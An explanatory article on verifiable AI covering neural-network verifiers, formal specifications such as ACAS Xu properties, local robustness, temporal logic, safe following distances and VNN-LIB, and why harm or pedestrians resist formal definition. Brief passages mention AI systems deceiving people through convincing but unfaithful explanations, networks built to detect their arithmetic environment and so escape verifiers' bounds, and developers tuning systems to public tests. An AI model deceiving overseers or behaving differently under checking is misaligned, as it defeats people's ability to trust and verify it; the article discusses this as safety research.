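# Verifiable AI: mathematical proof, formal safety specifications and self-explainable algorithms

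## What does it mean to verify an intelligent system?

Verifiable AI is the study of artificial intelligence systems whose behaviour someone other than the maker can check by reasoning and not only by testing. Some researchers prove theorems about machine-learning systems. Others try to write safety requirements precisely enough that a proof could settle whether a system meets them. Still others build algorithms whose explanations are part of the computation that produces the answer. The work on proof and specification grew out of formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to specify and check hardware and software. Formal methods have already succeeded with conventional software such as the operating-system kernel seL4. The work on explanation belongs to interpretable machine learning, which tries to make learned models understandable to people.

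### Testing and proof

Testing, the usual way to check a program, can show that it has bugs but never that it has none. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra reached this conclusion in *On the reliability of programs*, using the example of his university's computer, whose multiplication circuit handled numbers 27 binary digits long. That allows 2⁵⁴ different multiplications, and trying each of them once, at 2¹⁴ a second, would take about 30,000 years. Any feasible set of tests is therefore a tiny sample, which can miss whole classes of critical cases.

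Dijkstra's solution was to stop treating the circuit as a black box. Someone who knows how the multiplier works inside can argue that if it gets certain cases right, it must get all the others right too. Such an argument is a proof, and it covers every case included in its statement, even those nobody will ever test. It depends on finding some structure inside the mechanism to reason about. Dijkstra wanted programmers to create that structure deliberately, by writing only programs they could understand. Nobody writes a neural network this way, which is a large part of why verifying one is hard.

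### A network small enough to read

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns all others into zero. Training automatically adjusts the weights and constants until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples.

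Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network with two inputs and three ReLU neurons that a person can still read:

output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms sum to x₂, whatever its sign. If x₁ is the larger input, the first term adds x₁ − x₂ and the total is x₁. Otherwise, the first term is zero and the total is x₂. These two cases prove that the network outputs the larger of its two inputs for all of the infinitely many possible pairs.

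Beside it Bollig sets a network of the same shape with different numbers in it:

output = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

It is much less clear what this one does. Bollig tries the three inputs in the first three rows below. The last two rows follow from the same formula.

| Inputs | Larger input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 3 | 3.049 |
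| 4, 9 | 9 | 9.026 |
| 4, 93 | 93 | 92.79 |
| −5, −3 | −3 | 0.07 |
| 100, 0 | 100 | 107.9 |

After three trials, the network looks like a slightly inaccurate maximum function, which training might well produce. At (−5, −3), however, all three sums are negative, so ReLU turns each into zero and only the constant 0.07 is left. The output is the same at (−500, −300), so the error can grow without limit.

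Ordinary source code has named variables and branches, and a programmer wrote each line for some purpose. These two networks run the same program, which multiplies, adds and sets negative results to zero. They differ only in their numbers, and no single number, such as 0.84, means anything by itself. This makes even three neurons awkward to interpret, and networks in practical use can have millions of weights or far more. Still, as Bollig points out, a network follows a precise sequence of instructions just as a program does, so in principle we can prove things about it.

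### Specifications, verifiers and certificates

A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do, and a property is one requirement within it. One example of a property is that for every pair of inputs between 0 and 100, the output is within 1 of the larger input. Bollig's second network satisfies this in all three of his trials, but the property is false in general because (100, 0) is a counterexample, an input for which it fails. If the tolerance is widened from 1 to 8, the property becomes true. The proof is short because the network's function has only three flat pieces on this range, and checking the corners of each is enough.

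A verifier is a program that automatically tries to prove a property or find a counterexample. According to *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), it can return one of three answers: the property holds, the property is violated, or unknown. The third answer exists because exact calculation often takes too much computation. Many verifiers instead compute a region that is certain to contain every possible output but is larger than necessary. If the whole region is safe, the property holds. If part of the region is over the limit, the result is inconclusive, because that part may contain no real output.

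A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it finds a proof or a counterexample for every question it accepts. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) instead calls a verifier complete if it confirms every true property. By that definition, a program that searches for counterexamples and reports success whenever it finds none is complete, but it is not sound because its search can miss a counterexample.

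Verifiers are themselves software. *SoundnessBench* (2024) warns that even a verifier with a theoretically sound design may contain bugs, and that a mistaken "holds" is hard to detect unless someone finds a counterexample. One remedy is a certificate, such as a written-out proof, that a small independent program can check. Anyone relying on the result then has to trust the small checker instead of the large verifier. The trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold, includes this checker, the specification and the assumptions. The checker cannot establish that the specification and assumptions are right.

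### The form of a guarantee

Every guarantee of this kind is a claim that a given system meets a given specification under given assumptions. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) write it as a conditional in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*: if the environment satisfies the assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies the requirements. The guarantee can fail in three places even when the proof is flawless.

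The specification may be wrong. Russell and colleagues use a standard textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its container. It will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again, and a proof that it meets its requirement would be correct. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. Engineers distinguish verification (did I build the system right?) from validation (did I build the right system?). Proof covers only verification, and it cannot easily be extended to validation because "desirable" has no formal definition against which anyone could check the specification.

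A proof may rest on false assumptions. For example, a proof that a self-driving car keeps its distance might assume that other cars never brake harder than a certain rate. If one does, the proof is still valid, but it no longer guarantees that the car will keep its distance. Designers of traditional software can state such assumptions with some confidence because the software runs on a known machine, whereas a robot's designers only partly know its surroundings.

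A proof about a neural network may not hold for the deployed system, because verifiers treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Rounding makes the order of operations matter. In the common 64-bit format with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested failed to bound what the deployed networks computed. The worst cases require an attacker who can shape the network and knows where it will run. An honestly trained network is more likely to deviate slightly than to behave maliciously, but a slight deviation may still break a property that held only narrowly.

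Because of these conditions, formal verification can offer certainty and still be of limited use. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, describes verification as a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions. It adds that existing methods could not give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models.

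### Why researchers wanted proofs about AI

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), of Berkeley and Stanford, set out an early programme for the field in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper they circulated in July 2016 and revised the following year. The paper first describes how formal verification normally works. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and checks whether the system satisfies the property in that environment. If it does, the verifier sometimes produces a certificate; if it doesn't, the verifier usually produces a counterexample. The paper then describes the problems that arise when the system learns.

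In rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the features of the environment that matter, let alone the ways they can behave. Nobody has a formula for what separates a pedestrian from other objects, so there is no formal property against which to verify a vision component. The system also changes as new data arrive. The proof engines used in chip design mostly return yes or no, while verifying a robot also requires quantities, such as how much margin it has left. Finally, there was no established way to design a learning system to be correct from the start.

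Their most practical suggestion was to specify the behavior of the whole car when a learned component, such as the one that detects pedestrians, is hard to specify. "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to write down and does not mention machine learning, but whoever proves this property must still account for what happens when the vision component misses an object. Seshia and colleagues also proposed finding the weakest assumptions about the environment that suffice for the proof and having the car monitor them as it drives. They doubted that anyone could design a self-driving car to be correct in advance, and recommended combining proofs at design time with checks at run time and a simple, verified backup controller. The later Guaranteed Safe AI framework has a similar three-part structure.

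Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, made a more general case for formal argument. They discuss the risk of human extinction from AI and argue that some outcomes are too dangerous to test by experiment, such as whether a system will overthrow human society after it is deployed. Engineers face a milder version of this problem with bridges and rockets, so they test the components and use physics to reason about the whole. If one force is below 100 newtons and another is below 200, engineers can conclude that the two together stay below 300 without loading the bridge until it breaks. Writing the argument down also shows which assumptions, if false, would cause the bridge to collapse.

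The comparison is a better reason to want such arguments than to expect that we can produce them. Bridge builders can draw on well-established physics, but there is no equivalent for the effects of a powerful AI system on a society. Critch and Krueger accept that stating safety criteria on that scale would need input from other research, including models of human thinking. Even if this succeeds, they see a risk that developers may fix only the problems the formal tests detect if every test is public, much as a student who has seen the exam paper learns only those answers. When the stakes are very high, they recommend withholding some criteria from the designers and using them only for the final decision to deploy.

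### Where explanation comes in

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and for some purpose. Language, audience and purpose all matter. For example, a complete list of weights represents a network with perfect accuracy, but a rejected loan applicant would learn nothing from it.

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. In a self-explainable algorithm, the explanation is a step in computing the output. A simple case is a scoring sheet that adds points for each risk factor, since the points both produce the total and explain it. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) uses a looser definition, which requires only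 that the system giving the explanation is also the system being explained. A chatbot that answered a question and then made up reasons for its answer could meet that definition, so the stricter one is the useful one for verification.

The reasons the chatbot gives may not be faithful, meaning they may not reflect what actually determined the output. The US standards institute, NIST (2021), includes faithfulness among its four principles for explainable AI under the name "explanation accuracy". Critch and Krueger warn that if developers train a system to produce explanations that people find convincing, they are in effect training it to deceive people whenever it has made a mistake.

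Faithful explanations help with the weakest part of a guarantee, the specification. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people need explanations where the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. Postal sorting machines and aircraft collision avoidance do not need them, because errors have minor consequences or the problem has been thoroughly studied. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty, which engineers can quantify and reason about, as with an estimate of a missile's position. A bank that wants to lend fairly may have a notion of fairness too abstract to encode, and may not have thought of every way to violate it. Doshi-Velez and Kim also mention a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. A proof about cholesterol levels could not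 reveal the omission, but a doctor reading the system's reasons might notice it. This kind of check relies on the reader's judgement, and they concede that their field had little agreement on what interpretability is or how to measure it.

Explanations may also help with the proof itself. The argument about Bollig's first network was short because its formula can be read as "take x₂ and add whatever x₁ has over it". Seshia and colleagues expected that learned systems in general would be considerably easier to model for verification if they produced explanations in a form that formal tools can use. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs went together with a better understanding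 of the network, and more faithful explanations led to tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was small, patternless errors that no explanation covered and that accumulated through the calculation.

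## How is a safety criterion written as a formal specification?

A safety criterion usually begins as a sentence in ordinary language, but a verifier needs a formula. For neural networks, the formula most often has this form:

for all x: P(x) implies Q(f(x))

Here f is the function that the network computes, P is a condition on the input, and Q is a condition on the output. P defines the situations the criterion covers, and Q defines what must be true of the output in all of them. A counterexample is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) reports that verifiers typically take properties of this form, most commonly with linear conditions, which compare weighted sums with constants.

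### A collision-avoidance rule

The oldest benchmark in neural network verification is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concern about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 MB in total. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verifier of the same name, describes these networks. Each has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs scores for five possible advisories, "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and advises the one with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft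 lose vertical separation.

Property 3 of the benchmark is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". In the formula, it looks like this:

| Part of the requirement | Condition | In everyday units |
|---|---|---|
| (no distance mentioned) | 1500 ≤ distance ≤ 1800 feet | 457 to 549 m |
| directly ahead | −0.06 ≤ direction ≤ 0.06 radians | within 3.4° of dead ahead |
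| moving towards the aircraft | relative heading ≥ 3.10 radians | within 2.4° of head-on |
| (no speeds mentioned) | own speed ≥ 980, intruder's speed ≥ 960 feet per second | about 299 and 293 m/s |
| not "clear of conflict" | the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest | |

The first four rows make up P and the last is Q. The formula is much narrower than the sentence. It covers only a 300-foot band of distances, so it does not forbid "clear of conflict" at 2,000 feet. It also covers only pairs of very fast aircraft, which would meet in under a second if they were at the same height. Angles in ACAS Xu run from −π to π, so a relative heading of −3.12 is as close to head-on as 3.12, but only 3.12 satisfies the condition. *Reluplex* proved Property 3 for all 42 networks to which the property applied, but a reader who knew only the sentence would think this result covered far more than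 it does.

A failed proof can also show that the formula is wrong. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The verifier found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks it checked, but these turned out to be acceptable behaviour. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the property had not allowed for this. A counterexample to Property 8, by contrast, exposed a real disagreement between a network and the original table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining.

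### Comparing inputs, runs and networks

The inputs of ACAS Xu are physical quantities, so engineers could write down which situations they meant. With an image classifier that has to recognise pedestrians, they cannot. What people can specify instead is how the network's answers to related inputs should compare. The most common example is local robustness. For a chosen input x and a size δ, it requires:

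for all x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ, then decision(x′) = decision(x)

‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs, which can be measured in several ways. *Reluplex* takes the largest change to any single input value, while Bollig adds up all the changes. If every pixel of a 28 × 28 image changes by 0.01, the distance is 0.01 by the first measure and 7.84 by the second, so a value of δ means little until we know the measure. Local robustness also does not require the decision to be right, so a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can still be robust if it makes the same mistake on all nearby inputs.

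In local robustness x is fixed, so a single input x′ can be a counterexample. Monotonicity compares two runs of the same network, and both inputs vary:

for all x, x′: if x₁ ≤ x₁′ and all their other inputs are equal, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

If x₁ is a loan applicant's income and f is a credit score, this means that a higher income never lowers the score. A counterexample has to be a pair of applicants, because one applicant alone can't violate the property. Researchers use the term "hyperproperty" for a property that compares several runs of a system.

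The fairness property in Bollig's lecture notes has the same structure. R is the set of possible applicants:

for all x, x′ in R: if x and x′ agree on every feature that is not sensitive, then decision(x) = decision(x′)

Two applicants who differ only in gender or ethnicity must therefore get the same answer. This is one precise but fairly weak notion of fairness. A network that never receives gender as an input automatically satisfies it for gender, even if it uses a correlated feature such as occupation as a stand-in.

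Robustness also has a global version, in which x is no longer fixed. *Reluplex* requires that when any two inputs differ by at most δ, each output score differs by at most ε. Requiring nearby inputs to get the same decision would rule out any useful classifier, because inputs just either side of a decision boundary get different decisions. To check the global version, *Reluplex* joins two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and it succeeded only on small networks. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a newer variant that allows the decision to change only for inputs close to the boundary.

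A formula can also compare two different networks:

for all x in R: decision₁(x) = decision₂(x)

If this holds and the second network is much smaller, an engineer can safely use it in place of the first for inputs in R. All the properties so far combine linear inequalities with "and", "or", "not" and "for all". Bollig proves that for ReLU networks an algorithm can decide whether any formula of this kind is true, though he does not claim the algorithm is fast.

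### Behaviour over time

A robot makes one decision after another, and many requirements are about the whole sequence. Temporal logic expresses these by adding operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, start with linear temporal logic, whose basic statements are simply true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". Combining the operators gives some useful patterns:

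- always eventually A: the robot keeps coming back to A
- always (A implies eventually B): every request A gets a response B
- (not B) until A: B does not happen before A does

One example specification requires an office robot to keep returning to the kitchen, go to the meeting room straight after each visit, recharge periodically, always stay within wifi range and never drive on the epoxy floor. A route that leaves wifi range even for a moment violates the specification.

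"Eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot that responds to a request after a year still satisfies the second pattern. Signal temporal logic fixes this by attaching time intervals to the operators, as in "eventually, within 10 seconds". It also works with measured quantities, so it can give the margin by which a requirement is met or missed, as well as a yes or no. Under the rule in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the margin for a basic requirement such as "distance ≥ 5" is the distance minus 5. The margin for an "always" requirement is the smallest margin over time, and for an "eventually" requirement it is the largest.

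Suppose the requirement is that the distance always stays at least 5 m, and a sensor reads 9, 7, 6 and 8 m. The margins are 4, 2, 1 and 3 m. The smallest is 1 m, so the requirement holds by 1 m at the four readings, though the distance may have dropped below 5 m between them. If the third reading had been 4 m, the smallest margin would have been −1 m and the requirement would have failed. Researchers call this smallest margin "robustness", which is different from local robustness. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that a margin of exactly zero is inconclusive. Negating a requirement flips the sign of its margin, so at zero the requirement and its negation have the same margin.

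The extra expressiveness of signal temporal logic makes verification harder. Tumova and colleagues point out that verification problems are generally decidable for linear temporal logic, meaning that an algorithm can always settle them, but generally undecidable for signal temporal logic.

An ordinary sentence can also correspond to more than one formula. "Stop if the light is red and a pedestrian is near or a car is approaching" has two readings, and only one requires the robot to stop when the light is green and a car is approaching. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) presents an automatic translation method that preserves this kind of ambiguity instead of choosing one reading.

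### What is a safe following distance?

"Keep a safe distance" is a good test of whether a formula can capture a rule that depends on judgement. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care. The rules require that a self-driving car never cause an accident. They don't require that it never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot stop them from hitting it.

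For two cars driving in the same direction, they define the distance as safe if the rear car can avoid a collision in the following worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rules assume it can. The rear car takes some time to respond, during which it may even be accelerating, and then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. The minimum safe distance is therefore how far the rear car travels before stopping, minus how far the front car travels:

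d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b is its minimum braking and B is the front car's maximum braking. If d is negative, the required distance is zero.

For example, two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 1 s, then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car travels 20 + 1 = 21 m and speeds up to 22 m/s. It then needs 22² / 8 = 60.5 m to stop, for a total of 81.5 m. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 m, so the minimum safe distance is 81.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

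Under the rules, once the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time and must then brake at b or more for as long as the danger lasts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over successive dangerous episodes that a car following these rules never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later formally verified the rules, with separate theorems for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other.

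This guarantee has several assumptions:

- the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s² and never rolls backwards
- the rear car responds within 1 s and does not accelerate by more than 2 m/s² in that time
- the rear car can really brake at 4 m/s² or more, even on a wet road
- the rear car measures the gap and both speeds correctly

The specification has to assume a limit on how hard the front car can brake, because the rear car cannot determine it. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the safe distance rises to 61.5 m, and a rear car that kept 56.5 m could crash. Assuming stronger brakes makes the guarantee cover more cases but requires a longer gap. With no limit, the rear car must treat every car in front as if it were standing still and keep a gap of 81.5 m in this example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this would prevent normal traffic flow and conclude that regulators should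 set the assumed values.

Other papers express much the same rule with different formulas. German traffic law requires drivers to leave enough room to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks driving decisions made by a language model, formalizes this requirement without including any acceleration during the response time, and with the same numbers its formula gives 45 m instead of 56.5 m. *MakSafe* (2026) uses time to collision and counts a gap as safe if a crash would be more than 2 seconds away. Two cars at the same speed are not getting closer, so a gap of 1 m satisfies this rule. All three formulas are precise enough to verify, but a car could satisfy one while violating another. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as intentionally conservative, which suits a guarantee for cars on the road.

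### Getting the formula into a verifier

Most neural network verifiers read properties in a language called VNN-LIB, whose first version Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNNLIB and CoCoNet*, describe. A VNN-LIB file asks whether some input satisfies a list of conditions, so the user has to write down the opposite of the requirement. For Property 3, the file lists the bounds on the five inputs and then states that "clear of conflict", here Y0, does have the lowest score:

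```
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
(assert (<= Y0 Y2))
(assert (<= Y0 Y3))
(assert (<= Y0 Y4))
```

Any input that meets all these conditions is a counterexample to Property 3, and a proof that there is none proves the property.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could describe only one network with one input and one output, so specifying monotonicity or fairness required workarounds, such as merging two copies of a network into one file. It had no official grammar, and different verifiers came to accept incompatible variants. Users could not choose between exact real numbers and the rounded numbers that computers use. The format also did not define mathematically what a query meant, so no one could prove that a verifier answered the right question. Its files were hard to check by eye. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness property for an image classifier that can be written in one line but takes a couple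 of thousand lines in VNN-LIB.

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a replacement in December 2025, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out its theory the following May. A query can now name several networks and declare that two of them are the same. The monotonicity of a credit score that depends on income and debt can be written like this, after a line giving the version:

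```
(declare-network score
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(declare-network scoreAgain
  (equal-to score)
  (declare-input U float32 [2])
  (declare-output V float32 [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The verifier searches for two applicants with equal debts, where the second earns at least as much as the first but gets a lower score. The specification declares the two networks identical, so the verifier can reuse its results about one for the other. Version 2.0 also allows conditions on neurons inside a network and on networks that have the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

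Every quantity now has a type. With `float32`, the query is about 32-bit rounded arithmetic. With `real`, the user explicitly lets the verifier treat the network as a function of exact numbers and accepts that the answer may not hold for the deployed system. Roy and colleagues wrote the whole standard in the proof assistant Agda, a program that checks human-written mathematical definitions and proofs. This rules out inconsistencies within the standard, but users still have to negate their requirements by hand. The organisers of the field's annual competition planned to include version 2.0 benchmarks in 2026.

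A separate difficulty is that networks rarely work in the units that experts use. Property 1 of ACAS Xu requires a score of at most 1500. The score is the network's raw output multiplied by 373.95, plus 7.52, so the verifier checks that the raw output is at most 3.991. An aviation expert would not recognise that number, and a mistake in the conversion would produce a valid proof of the wrong property. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the quantities experts use with those the network uses.

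Their language, Vehicle, lets people write the property once, in meaningful units, and then translates it for training, for verifiers and for proof assistants. They demonstrate it on a car that has to stay on a road 6 m wide in a shifting crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 m. A neural network reads the current and previous sensor values, x and y, and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. The property it has to satisfy is:

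if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |network(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

The number 1.25 follows from the model of the car. The car's next position is twice its current position minus its previous one, plus the network's correction and the change in the wind. Sensor errors can add up to 0.75 m to this, and the wind can add 1 m. Subtracting both from the 3 m between the centre of the road and its edge leaves 1.25 m.

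In Agda, a person proves that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road. An automatic verifier proves that the trained network has the corresponding property in its own units, where positions from −4 to 4 m become numbers from 0 to 1. Vehicle connects the two proofs by translating the property, so nobody has to write two versions that might disagree.

*The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) presents CAISAR, which focuses on making one specification work with many tools. CAISAR can send the same property to nine verifiers. When a property includes something that VNN-LIB 1.0 cannot express, such as a unit conversion or a second network, it builds that calculation into a new, larger network. The verifier then only has to check a simple condition on the new network's output.

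Alberti and colleagues ran verifiers on the ten ACAS Xu properties, written in their original units. The verifier PyRAT ran out of time on four of the six properties that it had proved in rescaled form. The Python version of another verifier, Marabou, reported counterexamples to three properties that should have none, possibly because of a mismatch in numerical precision. Running several verifiers on the same specification helped expose such errors. The team also used CAISAR to specify, in only nine lines, that the outputs of two networks never differ by more than 0.125, but every verifier they tried on it ran out of time.

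## Why do many safety criteria resist formal specification?

An engineer can write conditions on distances and speeds directly, but not conditions on pedestrians or harm. Engineers train networks to find pedestrians because they have no formula for which images contain one. Harm has several formal definitions, but they can give different results for the same case.

### From pixels to pedestrians

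The embedding gap, between the quantities people reason about and the numbers a network uses, appears even with simple data. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues, an input is the answer to a yes-or-no question, encoded as 0 or 1. A verifier restricted to those two values must consider two cases per input, which makes over a million combinations for 20 inputs. Verifiers therefore usually allow any number from 0 to 1. A proof then still covers the real answers, but a counterexample may contain an input of 0.97, which is neither yes nor no.

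Simple arithmetic relates an aircraft sensor's readings to the terms of a safety criterion, but no such conversion exists for a camera image. The same problem arises in defining which inputs a criterion covers. Most possible combinations of pixel values look like static, and a pedestrian detector's output on them does not matter. A specification should cover only realistic inputs, but these usually have no exact definition. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the most common substitute is a small region around each training example, which amounts to requiring local robustness there.

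The regions used to specify local robustness can be too small to include any new images. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) measured the distances between images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The 2021 verification competition allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. Any two images of the same digit differ by much more than that in at least one pixel, so proving local robustness around every training image would cover none of the test images. Larger regions do not solve the problem, because they can include images that the network misclassifies. One training image of a 1 has an altered version 0.2 away that the network reads as an 8. A genuine test image of a 1 is further away, so a region large enough to include it would also include the altered version.

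### A second network as the definition

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose using a network to define what a formula cannot. Suppose f is a network that drives a car from camera images. They train another network, g, only to recognise stop signs, and then require:

for all x: if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

They call g a specification network. A verifier can handle this formula because it treats both networks as one large set of equations.

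The method assumes that g is right. If g misses a snow-covered stop sign, the property requires nothing of the car, and a proof can succeed even though the car drives past the sign. If both networks learned the same mistake from the same data, the proof will not reveal it. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data, preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply reference networks. Either way, g has to be trusted without proof, because proving that it recognises stop signs would require a definition of a stop sign.

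They tested the idea on very small networks, with at most three hidden layers of 35 neurons each. In one experiment, whenever the specification network recognised a certain class of image, the main network had to name that class. For German traffic signs, shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels, every network satisfied this property, which they attribute to the low resolution. For handwritten digits, the verifier found a counterexample every time except once, when it ran out of time. They had not trained the networks to satisfy the property. A counterexample shows only that the two networks disagree, so the mistake may be in the specification network's definition of the class.

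A specification network can also stand in for the missing definition of realistic inputs. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input, and it usually does so poorly on inputs unlike its training data. Xie and colleagues restricted a property to images that an autoencoder reproduced well. The counterexamples, which had often been random noise, then looked much more like digits, making them more useful for fixing the network.

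### Using the network's own neurons

Geng and colleagues take the specification from the network they are verifying. A ReLU neuron is on if the sum it receives is positive and off otherwise. For each digit, they record an activation pattern, which lists the neurons that are on for nearly all its training images and those that are off for nearly all of them. A setting δ defines "nearly all", so at δ = 0.99 the pattern includes every neuron in the same state for at least 99% of the images. The other neurons may be on or off. For the digit 1, the property to prove is that the network labels every input that follows the pattern as a 1.

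A smaller δ adds more neurons to the pattern, so fewer images follow it. For the digit 1, the results on test images were:

| δ | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern (out of 1,135) | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved the property for all possible inputs, not only those near a training image. The proof covers 84% of the test images of the digit 1. At δ = 1, the pattern covers 99% of them but is too loose, because some inputs that follow it get the wrong label and, for any two digits, one can construct an input that follows both patterns.

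The proof establishes only that the network classifies all inputs that follow the pattern as a 1, and it assumes that following the pattern is a good sign that an image shows a 1. If the network had learned to treat some meaningless smudge as a 1, the smudge could also follow the pattern, and the proof would still be valid. A specification taken from a network can show that the network's behaviour is consistent, but the evidence that it is correct still comes from labelled test images.

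The method worked less well on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, where no pattern held for every training image of a class. Geng and colleagues took seven photographs around which the network was known not to be robust, and considered only altered versions that followed the pattern. With changes of up to 0.012 per pixel and δ = 0.9, they could rule out one particular wrong label for six of the seven, but for only three when the changes were ten times larger.

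### Did the car harm its driver?

Harm is hard to define because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 also saves 80%, but kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction, including some who would have recovered untreated. These make up 10% of all patients if the allergy is as common among people who would have recovered as among those who would have died.

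A clinical trial cannot measure this 10%, because no patient can be both treated and untreated. Treatment 2 would harm nobody if the allergy affected only people who would have died without treatment, and 20% of patients if it affected only people who would have recovered without treatment, but the trial would give the same survival rates in both cases. To check a rule such as "harm at most 5% of patients", a verifier would therefore need a causal model of how each patient's outcome depends on the treatment and the patient's characteristics.

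Richens and colleagues define harm by comparing what happened with what a default action would have led to:

harm = average of max(0, U(default outcome) − U(actual outcome))

U is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person. The average covers everything that might have happened under the default action, given what did happen. Benefit has the same formula with the two terms swapped.

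Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare the outcome with a default *level of wellbeing* instead. In their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- the person ends up below the default level
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one

To decide what caused what, they may hold some facts fixed while changing the action. In one of their examples, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a moment later a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack the cannonball would have killed him, so by a simple comparison the heart attack did him no harm. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack did harm him.

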